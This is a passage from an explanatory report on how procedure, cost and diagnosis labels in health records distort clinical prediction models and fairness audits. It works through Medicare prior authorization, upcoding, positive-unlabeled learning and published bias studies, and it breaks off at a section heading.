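*Prior authorization* is an insurer's requirement that a doctor obtain approval before providing a service. A refusal affects the label differently from a denied claim because it may prevent the operation from happening. If an insurer denies a claim after surgery, the operation has happened but may be missing from the data.

Private insurers routinely use prior authorization. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard requests and individual-market insurers refused 18%. Patients and doctors rarely appeal, but 67% of appeals in Medicare Advantage succeed. People who appeal probably have stronger cases, so the 67% rate shouldn't be applied to all refusals. Still, some people who didn't appeal would probably have won.

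Traditional Medicare, by contrast, rarely required prior approval. Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements* reports that under 1% of the program's spending on doctors' services and outpatient care needed approval in 2023. Two people with the same spinal condition and the same surgeon could therefore have different chances of a recorded procedure because one had joined a private plan.

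In January 2026 Medicare began a trial of prior authorization in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or waste. These include steroid injections for back pain, fusion of the neck vertebrae and an operation to clean out an arthritic knee, but not knee replacement. According to GAO, a doctor can either ask for approval first or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Technology companies carry out the reviews, are encouraged to use AI, and earn a share of the spending they prevent. A human clinician must review every refusal.

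The first evidence on its effects comes from a study in *JAMA*. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, the researchers compared health records from the six states with records from the rest of the country, from two years before the trial until six months after it began. Relative to the trend elsewhere, back injections fell by 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%. Use of services that Medicare had planned to include but then left out did not fall significantly, so the approval rule probably caused the drop.

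Here too the label changed while the disease stayed the same, since back pain did not become 15% less common in those states. Unlike in 2018, patients actually received less treatment, so searching for more codes will not find the missing injections. If those injections were useless, a 1 now indicates need more reliably than before, but if they were necessary, the rule created new false 0s. Hannah Neprash, who led the study, says in Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) that the researchers cannot yet tell which it was.

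This effect changed over time, so a developer could not correct for it by adding 15% to the counts. The drop in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second. The drop may also have varied by state, since each state has its own contractor. Virtix, which handles Washington, refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to government records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained in a lawsuit. Innovaccer, which handles Ohio, told the government before the launch that it would approve every request until its software was ready.

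Delays in approval can change a label even when the procedure is eventually approved. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma man who gets a spinal injection every quarter. In February he went to the clinic, learned that he now needed approval, and had to return about a month later. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) cites a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, where approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks. If a label counts only procedures within a fixed period, some of these patients will be labeled 0 because they were treated after it ended.

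The trial is due to run until the end of 2031, and Medicare may add services. Congress could stop it sooner, because the law that currently funds it expires on 11 December 2026.

### When late treatment looks like a relapse

Delays can also produce false 1s. Khor, Basu and colleagues (2022), in *Using Biased Proxy As Outcomes for Prediction Models*, studied 175 people who had surgery for bowel cancer in one large American health system. Care records rarely show directly that a cancer has returned, so researchers use algorithms that infer it from later treatment. Khor and colleagues applied previously validated algorithms, then read the patients' charts to see who had actually relapsed.

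Overall the algorithms did well. When they indicated a recurrence, the chart agreed 85% of the time, and when they indicated none, it agreed 95% of the time. But the share of indicated recurrences that were real was 90% for White patients, 82% for Black patients and 73% for Hispanic patients. These errors inflated the estimated risk of recurrence within five years:

| Patients | Five-year recurrence inferred from treatment | Five-year recurrence in the charts |
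|---|---|---|
| White | 37% | 37% |
| Black | 55% | 43% |
| Hispanic | 57% | 41% |

The charts suggested that this was partly because some patients from minority groups had started their first course of treatment late, and the algorithms had misclassified it as treatment for a recurrence. Slow access to care would usually lower a group's count of operations, but here it raised the count of recurrences. A model trained on these labels would overestimate the risk of recurrence for Black and Hispanic patients, and doctors relying on it might recommend unnecessary tests or treatment.

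The sample is small, with only about 19 Black patients, so reclassifying one of them would change the 82% figure by at least five percentage points. The exact sizes of the gaps are therefore uncertain. The mechanism is more convincing because the researchers found it by reading individual charts, and it could affect any label that relies on the timing of treatment. The study also shows how a proxy can pass a validation test on the whole population and still be much less accurate for some groups.

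### Upcoding and the diagnoses around the label

*Upcoding* means reporting more diagnoses, or more serious ones, to be paid more. It mainly affects diagnosis codes rather than procedure codes because of how Medicare Advantage pays private insurers. The government pays an insurer a monthly amount for each member, which rises with a risk score based on the member's recorded diagnoses. The insurer therefore receives more money for an extra diagnosis but has to pay for an extra operation itself. Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Feature Selection* that insurers pay contractors to search patients' charts for diagnoses to add.

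MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) estimates that Medicare will spend 14% more on the members of private plans in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare, a difference of $76 billion. According to HMP Global Learning Network, about 11 percentage points come from the plans' healthier membership and about 4 from more intensive coding, which would be roughly $20 billion. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the insurance industry group Better Medicare Alliance, disputes the coding estimate. It cites an analysis by leaders of the agency that runs Medicare, which puts the effect of coding at 1.5% to 2%.

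Both estimates compare private plans with traditional Medicare, where doctors have less reason to record every illness. Some of the extra diagnoses may therefore be real conditions that traditional Medicare's records omit. The difference is a problem for a prediction model either way, because the same code describes different patients in the two systems.

Researchers who build models to predict surgery use diagnosis codes as features and to choose which patients to include. Suppose 10% of people with serious complications of diabetes have a knee replacement, compared with 20% of people with milder diabetes. If an insurer records 100 people from each group as having complications, 15% of the people with that code will have the surgery. A model trained on the insurer's data would then overestimate the chance of surgery for people who really have complications, even though every operation was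 recorded correctly.

In 2024 Medicare removed malnutrition and angina from the payment formula because insurers could too easily overreport them, and it gave diabetes the same weight with or without complications. Insurers now have less reason to look for malnutrition, angina and diabetic complications, so these diagnoses may be recorded less often for reasons unrelated to patients' health.

Kaur and colleagues prove that excluding every diagnosis insurers can inflate is generally not the best policy for a payment formula. An easily inflated diagnosis can be worth keeping if it predicts the outcome well and the other available features are just as easy to inflate. Removing it makes more sense when a substitute is harder to manipulate. Their result assumes that insurers respond to the formula itself. That is not usually true of a model that predicts surgery, but the advice about substitutes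 still applies. For diabetes, a blood-sugar measurement may be a safer feature than a billing code.

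## What does a procedure label do to a model's scores and to fairness tests?

Referral, consent, insurance and coding all affect a prediction model by changing how often a person who needs surgery has a label of 1, and a single equation describes the effect.

### What the model learns

Consider people who share the same features x, such as age and X-ray findings, and belong to the same group g, such as a sex, a race or a region. Let n be the probability that one of them needs surgery. Let s be their treatment propensity, or chance of a recorded operation if they need one, and let u be the chance if they do not. The 1s in the data come partly from people in need (n × s) and partly from people not in need ((1 − n) × u), so the probability of a recorded operation is

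p = n·s + (1 − n)·u

All three quantities can vary with x and g. A flexible model with enough data will output p, because training moves its scores toward the frequencies in the records. *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021) derives the version with u = 0 for diseases that doctors often fail to diagnose. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves the general form for any yes-or-no label that can be wrong in both directions.

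Suppose that 64% of patients with severe findings need surgery, that 70% of those who need it receive it, and that 10% of the rest also do. The model's score for these patients will be 0.64 × 0.7 + 0.36 × 0.1, or 0.484. A clinic that read this score as the probability of needing surgery would underestimate that probability by about 16 percentage points.

The equation can be rearranged as p = u + n(s − u). If s and u are the same for everyone and s is larger than u, the score rises in a straight line with need. If s equals u, people have the operation equally often whether or not they need it, so the label contains no information about need.

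The rest of this section sets u to zero, so p = n·s. This is a simplification, since some operations do little for the patient.

### When the ranking survives

When u is zero, a 1 means need, but a 0 can mean either no need or untreated need. Computer scientists call this problem *learning from positive and unlabeled data*. In the simplest case, every person in need has the same chance of an operation. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018), a survey of the field, shows that a model's scores are then too low by a constant factor but still rank people correctly by need. A developer who knew s could divide the scores by it to recover n.

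The ranking can also stay correct when s varies. If surgeons operate more readily when the need is clearer, s rises with n, so ranking people by n·s gives the same order as ranking them by n. Menon and colleagues prove a broader result that also allows for some operations without need. A procedure label may therefore rank people reasonably well within one clinic whose patients all have similar access.

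The ranking fails when the propensity s depends strongly on something other than need. Bekker and Davis give the example of socioeconomic status, which affects whether a sick person sees a doctor. A patient with a 60% chance of needing surgery and a propensity of 0.3 scores 0.18, below a patient with a 30% chance and a propensity of 0.7, who scores 0.21.

### Why the label cannot separate need from access

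Suppose that 22.4% of the severe patients in a group have a recorded operation. It could be that 64% need one and 35% of those get it, that 32% need one and 70% of those get it, or that only 22.4% need one and all of them get it. Each case gives the same rate, so the labels fit all three equally well.

If nobody has an unnecessary operation, the data show that at least 22.4% of these patients need one, but not whether more do. Bekker and Davis (2018) point out in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* that a propensity of 1 for everyone always explains the data perfectly. A developer who treats recorded operations as need has chosen that explanation, usually without saying so.

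Extra assumptions can make it possible to separate n from s, but the estimates then depend on those assumptions. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, prove that n and s can be separated if both follow logistic formulas with different weights. Shanmugam and Pierson assume instead that people with the same symptoms are equally likely to be ill in every group, and that the chance of diagnosis is constant within each group. These assumptions let them estimate how much more common an illness is in one group than in another, but not how common it is in either.

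### Two groups with the same need

The equation has its most serious effects when two groups have equal need but unequal access. In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people. In each group, 250 have severe findings, of whom 160 need surgery, and 750 have mild findings, of whom 40 need surgery. Of the people who need surgery, 70% in group A and 35% in group B have it, and nobody else does. The records therefore show 140 operations in A and 70 in B, although 200 people in each group needed one.

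If the model's inputs include each person's group, severe patients score 0.64 × 0.7 = 0.448 in A and 0.64 × 0.35 = 0.224 in B. Mild patients score 0.037 in A and 0.019 in B. If the clinic offers an early appointment to everyone who scores above 0.3, all the severe patients in A get one and nobody in B does.

A threshold of 0.3 for recorded operations amounts to a different threshold for need in each group. A person in A passes it if their chance of needing surgery is above 43% (0.3/0.7), while a person in B passes only if theirs is above 86% (0.3/0.35). Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would include the severe patients in both groups, but only because the example has just two levels of severity. With more levels, people in B would still have to be twice as likely to need surgery as people in A to get the same score.

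If the developer removes group from the features, the model gives all 500 severe patients a score of 0.336, based on the 168 operations among them. It gives all mild patients a score of 0.028, so the clinic then treats the two groups alike.

| | Group known: A | Group known: B | Group hidden: A | Group hidden: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for severe findings | 0.448 | 0.224 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
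| Severe patients with a recorded operation | 44.8% | 22.4% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Severe patients who need surgery | 64% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| People above the threshold of 0.3 | 250 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| People in need above the threshold | 160 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |

### What an audit against the label would find

An auditor with no data on need can only compare the scores with recorded operations. The model that uses each person's group as an input would pass this check because it is perfectly calibrated to recorded operations, even though it offers nobody in B an appointment. Severe patients in A score 0.448 and 44.8% of them have an operation, while severe patients in B score 0.224 and 22.4% have one.

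The model without group information would fail the audit because it predicts 105 operations in each group, while 140 took place in A and 70 in B. The auditor would conclude that the model overestimates risk in B by half and underestimates it in A. But 200 patients in each group needed the operation, so the model underestimates need equally in both.

A common remedy for such a finding is to recalibrate the scores separately for each group, which here means multiplying the scores in A by 4/3 and those in B by 2/3. This puts the unequal access back into the model. Severe patients again score 0.448 in A and 0.224 in B, and everyone in B falls below the threshold.

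Some other tests, such as comparing sensitivity between groups, do expose the problem in this example. The model with group information flags 112 of the 140 people who had operations in A and none of the 70 in B. The comparison works because everyone in need within a group had the same chance of an operation, so the people who had one are representative of those who needed one. Suppose instead that surgeons in B still performed 70 operations but only on patients with severe findings. The model without group information would then flag all 70, so its sensitivity against the label would be 100% in B and 80% in A. An auditor would think it favoured B, although it still flags 80% of the people in need in each group.

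A developer who relied on AUROC against recorded operations would choose the wrong model. Adding group information raises that AUROC from 0.807 to 0.840, but AUROC against need is 0.844 with or without it. The whole improvement comes from predicting who gets treated. The choice of model still affects which patients are seen. If the clinic has 250 appointments and uses the model with group information, they all go to group A and reach 160 people in need. Without group information, the clinic could draw lots among the 500 severe patients and would reach 160 people in need on average, half of them in group B.

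Comparing AUROC within each group would not reveal this harm even if the auditor knew who needed surgery, because both groups would score 0.844. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, therefore also use a measure that compares people across groups, though computing it requires knowing who needed surgery. In the example with group information, a random person in need from A outranks a random person not in need from B about 98% of the time, while a random person in need from B outranks a random person not in need from A only 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

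*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) shows with crime data that real audits can be just as sensitive to missing 1s. Courts want to know who will reoffend, but the records show only who was arrested. COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, appears calibrated by race when researchers compare it with rearrests. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that this finding could disappear if 20 white defendants, all at one score level, had reoffended without being caught. They also built a model with data from Pennsylvania, and it seemed to overestimate risk for white offenders, much as the model without group information seems to overestimate risk in B. That apparent error could disappear if 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest.

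The figures are based on the arrangements of missing cases that would change the result most, so they show what the data cannot rule out, not what probably happened. For white defendants, COMPAS had an AUROC of about 0.69 when measured against rearrest. If a further 5% of them had reoffended undetected, its AUROC against actual reoffending could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76.

Software designed to identify the source of a disparity can also fail. *KAISEN* (2026) describes an audit tool for clinical risk models that is meant to distinguish label errors from model errors. In 48 simulated runs that contained both, the tool attributed the disparity to the model 21 times and to the labels 27 times. In another test of 48 runs, the tool was given wrong information about which features were proxies. The model caused the disparity in every run, but the tool reported no material disparity in 36 runs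 and attributed the disparity to the labels in the other 12.

Developers sometimes require a model to meet a fairness criterion during training. According to *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020), this can improve accuracy when label errors are equally common in every group, but it can do harm when they are not. If only one group has faulty labels, enforcing the criterion can make predictions worse for the group with correct labels.

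### How other features reveal the group

Hiding group membership helped in the example because findings were the only other feature, and they had the same distribution and meaning in both groups. Models that predict surgery usually have many more features, some of which differ between groups.

Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B have private insurance, and that within each group insurance is unrelated to need or to the chance of an operation. The developer leaves group out of the model but includes insurance. Most privately insured patients belong to A, so the model gives severe patients a score of 0.403 if they have private insurance and 0.269 if they do not. At the threshold of 0.3, the clinic now offers appointments to 200 severe patients in A and 50 in B. It reaches 64% of the people in need in A and 16% in B.

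Adding a second such feature brings the scores closer to those of a model that is given the group. Suppose 80% of A and 20% of B have seen a specialist before, and that within each group these visits are again unrelated to need or insurance. A severe patient with private insurance and a past visit then scores 0.435, and one with neither scores 0.237. The effect could be stronger in real data, since insurance and specialist visits also directly change a person's chance of surgery. Past visits are harder to judge because they may indicate illness as well as access.

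Medical records contain many subtler clues to race. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) reports that a model could distinguish Black from White patients by their clinical notes with an AUROC of 0.83. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the AUROC only to 0.73. Doctors who tried the same task were right 54% of the time, so a person reviewing the features may not notice that they reveal race. *RIDDLE* (Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky, 2018) estimated race and ethnicity from disease histories, and *Bias in vital signs* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models could learn them from vital signs alone.

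Biased labels seem to do more harm when the features strongly reveal a patient's group. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), label bias caused the most unfairness in datasets with such features. Even when label bias was fairly weak, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data could be better for that group. In the worked example, a model trained only on A would give severe patients in both groups a score of 0.448, so the clinic would treat them alike. This works only if the features mean the same thing in both groups, which the developer cannot check from the labels.

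Chang and colleagues study what happens when doctors order a diagnostic test less often for some groups than for others and developers label untested patients as healthy. Unequal testing causes no gap in how well a model ranks patients in two groups if the groups have the same mix of features and the same risk at every value of those features, and the model has no group information. They consider these conditions unlikely in practice.

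If groups differ only in their mix of features, the effect depends on which group doctors undertest. Chang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions that include the features fully determining who is ill, that undertesting the lower-risk group causes no gap, so the danger is in undertesting the higher-risk group. They also consider groups in which the same symptoms imply different risks. Heart attacks, for example, can present differently in women and men.

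That last possibility limits what hiding the group from the model can achieve. Suppose 200 of the 250 severe patients in B needed surgery, instead of 160. A model without group information would give all 250 a score of 0.364, the same as patients in A who are less likely to need surgery. A model with group information would lower their score to 0.28, because only 70 of them, or 35% of the 200 who need surgery, have the operation. Neither model would give the patients in B a higher score to reflect their greater need.

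Using the scores can also make the next set of labels worse. Chang and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a model underestimates risk in an undertested group, doctors follow its advice, and the group gets even fewer tests. The same could happen with surgery. If a clinic gives early appointments only to people above the threshold, fewer people in B will reach a surgeon, and a model trained on the following year's records will score them even lower.

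### When more features make predictions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding a feature can make a model's scores worse when the label is a proxy for the true outcome. Developers often include every available feature because they assume extra information can only help. Under the paper's rule, a developer should leave a feature out if, among people who are alike on the model's other features, it is linked to the proxy but either not linked to the true outcome or linked to it in the opposite direction.

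The rule follows from a formula for squared error, the average squared difference between score and outcome. Adding a feature changes the squared error on the true outcome by G − 2C. G, which is never negative, is how much the feature reduces squared error on the proxy. C is the average covariance between the true outcome and the score from the model that includes the feature, among people with the same values for the other features. If C is zero or negative, the feature makes predictions of the true outcome worse.

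In the worked example, group membership adds no information about need beyond the findings, so C is zero. Adding group to the model reduces the squared error on recorded operations from 0.0762 to 0.0730, and a developer who checked only that error would keep the feature. But adding group also raises the squared error on need from 0.1191 to 0.1223. Both changes are 0.0032 in size, as the formula implies.

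A feature can still be worth including if it predicts the true outcome well enough. By the formula, a feature helps when C is more than half of G. For example, if only 80 of the 250 severe patients in B needed surgery, group would be a real sign of need. Including it would improve predictions of need, even though unequal access doubles the apparent difference between the groups.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use arrests to show that a feature can be linked in opposite directions to a label and to the outcome it stands for. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, where each offence is more likely to lead to an arrest. That person has probably committed fewer offences. They are more likely to be arrested again but less likely to reoffend, provided the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour. A model that uses neighbourhood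 to predict arrests correctly gives this person the higher score, but that score wrongly ranks them as more likely to reoffend.

The same reasoning applies to surgery. Suppose two patients have each seen a specialist three times for knee pain, but one lives beside the hospital and the other lives a day's travel away. The distant patient is probably in more pain, having made that trip three times, yet the nearby patient is more likely to have an operation recorded. Including distance in a model may therefore improve its predictions of who has surgery but worsen its predictions of who needs it.

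A developer can measure how a feature relates to the proxy, but usually not how it relates to the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had real arrest data for 25,918 felony cases from an American county, but had to simulate offences under a range of assumptions. Leaving out neighbourhood helped when they assumed that people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record, but hurt when they assumed these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Whether to include neighbourhood therefore depends on what the developer believes about crime and policing, which cannot be determined from the arrest data.

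Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had a better measure of the true outcome in their health-care test. It used data from a study of a commercial algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs (see the next section). They trained two models to predict future costs. One had 150 predictors, including demographics, current health and past spending. The other had only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every programme size they tested, the smaller model selected more of these high-need patients and more Black patients.

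This is good evidence that removing features can improve both accuracy and fairness when the label is a proxy. However, the researchers removed all 22 predictors at once, so the comparison does not show which ones caused the harm. They also used a synthetic version of the patient data, released to protect privacy. Finally, recorded chronic diseases are an imperfect measure of need because they depend partly on access to doctors.

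Some label errors don't justify removing features. In their supplement, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the proxy equals the true outcome plus random error unrelated to any feature, extra information does no harm and usually helps. A hospital coder's occasional typing mistakes might come close to meeting this condition, but errors caused by differences in referral or insurance do not.

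### What a proxy-based test can show about need

Auditors usually have only proxies, so they need to know which conclusions a proxy can support. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) uses causal graphs to study this question. In these graphs, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. The paper focuses on a fairness criterion called *sufficiency*, which requires that people with the same score have the same outcome rate regardless of group.

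In the graph for surgery, an arrow runs from need to the operation. If a patient's group affects the operation only by affecting need, the operation counts as an unbiased proxy for need. The proxy is biased if group also affects the operation by another route, such as referral or insurance. Drawing the graph requires knowledge of how patients reach surgery, because we cannot tell from the labels alone whether another route exists.

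If a proxy is unbiased, a failed fairness test shows a real difference, because groups with the same score but different rates of the proxy must also have different rates of the true outcome. A passed test is weaker evidence, because a noisy proxy can hide a real difference. Concluding that the model is fair also requires assuming that the proxy carries enough information about the true outcome.

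A biased proxy supports neither conclusion by itself. Under additional assumptions, which Mhasawade and colleagues leave partly unspecified, passing the test on a biased proxy implies failing it on the true outcome. In a version of the worked example with more levels of severity, some patients from A and B would share a score of 0.224 and have the same chance of a recorded operation, so the model would pass. But those from A would have a 32% chance of needing surgery, and those from B would have a 64% chance.

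Simulations supported this analysis. Mhasawade and colleagues trained a model on a biased proxy and gave it group information. The model met the criterion for that proxy but not for the true outcome. It also failed the criterion for two unbiased proxies, more clearly for the less noisy one. An auditor with a second, unbiased proxy could therefore detect a problem that a test against the training label would miss.

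They also tested this on the synthetic patient data that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used, treating medical spending as the biased proxy and the number of chronic conditions as the unbiased one. When a model predicted spending without using race, White patients had higher spending than Black patients with the same score, while Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race to the model equalized spending at the score they examined but widened the gap in chronic conditions. Recalibration by group causes the same harm in the worked example. An auditor who looked only at spending would have recorded adding race as an improvement.

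The graphs assume that a patient's features affect the proxy only through the true outcome, but a feature such as insurance can directly affect whether the patient has an operation. The method also needs at least one unbiased proxy, and Mhasawade and colleagues leave open how to recognise a biased proxy when no unbiased one is available.

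## What have studies of cost and diagnosis labels found?

Hospitals can rarely compare their records of operations with an independent measure of who needed an operation. Researchers have made similar comparisons for two other labels, the cost of a patient's care and the diagnoses in a patient's record. Like operations, costs and diagnoses usually enter the record only after a person has reached a doctor, which is the main weakness of all three labels.

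### Strokes and sinusitis

*Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) illustrated the problem using a model that predicts strokes from health records. Its statistically significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury, which have no obvious connection with strokes. According to *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, these entries simply indicate people who use a lot of health care.

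Someone who sees a doctor about blocked sinuses will probably also go to hospital if one arm suddenly feels weak, and the hospital may then record a stroke, whereas someone who avoids doctors may stay at home with the same weakness and have a label of 0. The model therefore predicts partly who seeks care for a stroke, as well as who has one. Mullainathan and Obermeyer stress that health data measure both the outcome and the features imperfectly. Here the habit of seeking care affects both, so sinusitis becomes linked to recorded stroke for reasons unrelated to blood vessels.

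Some of these predictors could also reflect illness. Doctors mostly offer colon screening to older people, who have more strokes, and a fall can be a sign of frailty. A list of predictors cannot show how much of each link comes from illness and how much from use of care. Separating the two requires a measure of illness that the model was not trained on.

### An algorithm that predicted costs

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had several such measures. They studied software that American health systems use to choose patients for *high-risk care management*, which gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. These programmes are expensive, so places are limited. By industry estimates, similar tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

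The software used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, to predict the total cost of their care the next year. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th percentile, the patient's own doctor considered whether the programme would help.

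Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial algorithm's label. Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, scores, label and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. Every patient had insurance, so being uninsured cannot explain their findings.

The scores looked fair when judged against costs, because Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

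The scores were far from fair when judged by how ill patients were. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Their HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate from earlier research that a gap of that size implies a 30% difference in mortality.

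The count of chronic conditions, like cost, depends partly on access to doctors. If doctors missed more illness in Black patients, the true gap would be larger than the gap in the count. The laboratory results help address this problem because they do not depend on a doctor's choice of diagnosis code, although a doctor at this hospital still had to order the test.

The cause was lower spending on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost more on average ($8,442 a year, compared with $7,540 for White patients) because they were sicker. But they cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, or $1,144 less after adjustment for which conditions they had. They had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialist visits, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. An auditor who looked only at average costs would not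 have seen that Black patients received less care than their illnesses called for.

The researchers ran a simulation to estimate the effect on places in the programme. They replaced a White patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients on either side were equally ill. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model is unlikely to reach 46.5%, because the swaps used the conditions that patients turned out to have in the year the software was trying to predict.

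### Changing only the label

A second experiment gives a better idea of what a developer could achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. All three used the same method and excluded race, but each predicted a different label: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

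| Label used in training | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those with the top 3% of risk scores, but barely changed the share of avoidable costs that the top 3% accounted for. A developer who compared the models only on avoidable costs would have seen little difference between them.

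Doctors' judgement did little to correct the original scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference well within the range of chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have raised it to 26.9%.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, without changing the rest of the model. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

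Cost was a defensible target because the programme was partly meant to save money, sicker people cost more on average, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used tools by how well they predicted costs. The study also does not show which patients benefit most from the programme. Health systems assume that those with the greatest needs do, and predicting a count of chronic conditions relies on that assumption as much as predicting cost does.

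### Later work on tools that predict use of care

In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue that this mechanism is distinct from other sources of algorithmic bias and harder to detect. The cost algorithm, for example, passed the obvious test of comparing its scores with the costs it was built to predict. Besides replacing the label, removing features can help, as it did in the cost model that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested.

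In India, many people who need care receive none. In *Correcting historical bias in machine learning predictions of healthcare utilization in India*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2026) used a national survey of 55,698 people aged 45 and over to predict how often each would visit a clinic or enter hospital. They used *gradient boosting*, which adds together many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They trained one model on everyone and another only on people with no reported unmet need for care, which left out 4,421 respondents.

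The first model predicted 137,488 outpatient visits in a year, almost exactly the 137,301 that people had reported. The second predicted 8.9% more. For hospital admissions, it predicted 9.6% more overall and 28.2% more among the 40% of people with the lowest household spending. Lee and colleagues suggest that the difference may reflect past barriers to care, whose effects the first model reproduced in its predictions.

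This is weaker evidence of hidden need than it appears. The published averages imply that the 4,421 people left out had essentially no visits or admissions, so removing them automatically raises average use by 8.6%. In the low-spending group, the same calculation gives a rise of 11.6%, close to the 11.4% rise in the second model's predictions of outpatient visits. The 28.2% rise for admissions is too large to explain this way, but Lee and colleagues caution that the two training groups also differ in other ways. The survey provides more direct evidence that access is unequal. Unmet need affected 12.0% of people in the poorest fifth and 5.6% in the richest.

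### When the direction depends on the label

The American and Indian studies both suggest that labels based on use of care understate the needs of disadvantaged groups. A study of opioid use disorder, an addiction to drugs such as heroin or prescription painkillers, shows that a label can also overstate need.

In *Bias in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Park, Singh and colleagues (2020) considered how a health service could find the patients at highest risk when it cannot offer medication to everyone with the disorder. They had claims for 42,525 patients in Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Past treatment would have been a poor label, because 24.1% of White patients had received the medication but only 8.6% of Black patients had. After adjustment for illness and earlier use of care, the odds of receiving it were 3.18 times as high for White patients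 as for Black patients.

Park and colleagues tried four other labels. Each marked the top tenth of patients on one measure: total cost of care, cost of emergency room visits, cost of emergency psychiatric admissions, or number of psychiatric diagnoses. The labels based on total cost and emergency room cost favoured Black patients by classifying more of them as high-risk, while the two psychiatric labels favoured White patients.

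Lack of treatment may be one reason why costs favoured Black patients here. Patients who received medication had fewer emergency visits and lower costs, so a group that seldom receives it is likely to have higher costs. Poor access can therefore raise a label's value as well as lower it, as it did when late treatment for bowel cancer looked like a relapse. But the Black patients were also older and had more physical illnesses, so some of their higher costs probably reflected greater need.

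The result also depended on the choice of fairness test. With emergency room costs as the label, the model classified different shares of Black and White patients as high-risk, but its sensitivity was similar in both groups. Park and colleagues then reweighted the training data to make the groups more equal. With total cost as the label, the reweighted model correctly identified 37 more White patients and 8 fewer Black patients. If high costs reflected real need, the reweighting took help away from Black patients who needed it.

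Park and colleagues recommend choosing the label most closely related to the problem, in this case a psychiatric diagnosis. That is reasonable, but a psychiatric diagnosis also depends on who gets to see a doctor about their mental health. The study shows that the direction of apparent bias can change with the label. However, the researchers acknowledge that they had no gold standard against which to check the labels, so they could not determine which direction was right.

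### Checking diagnoses against blood tests

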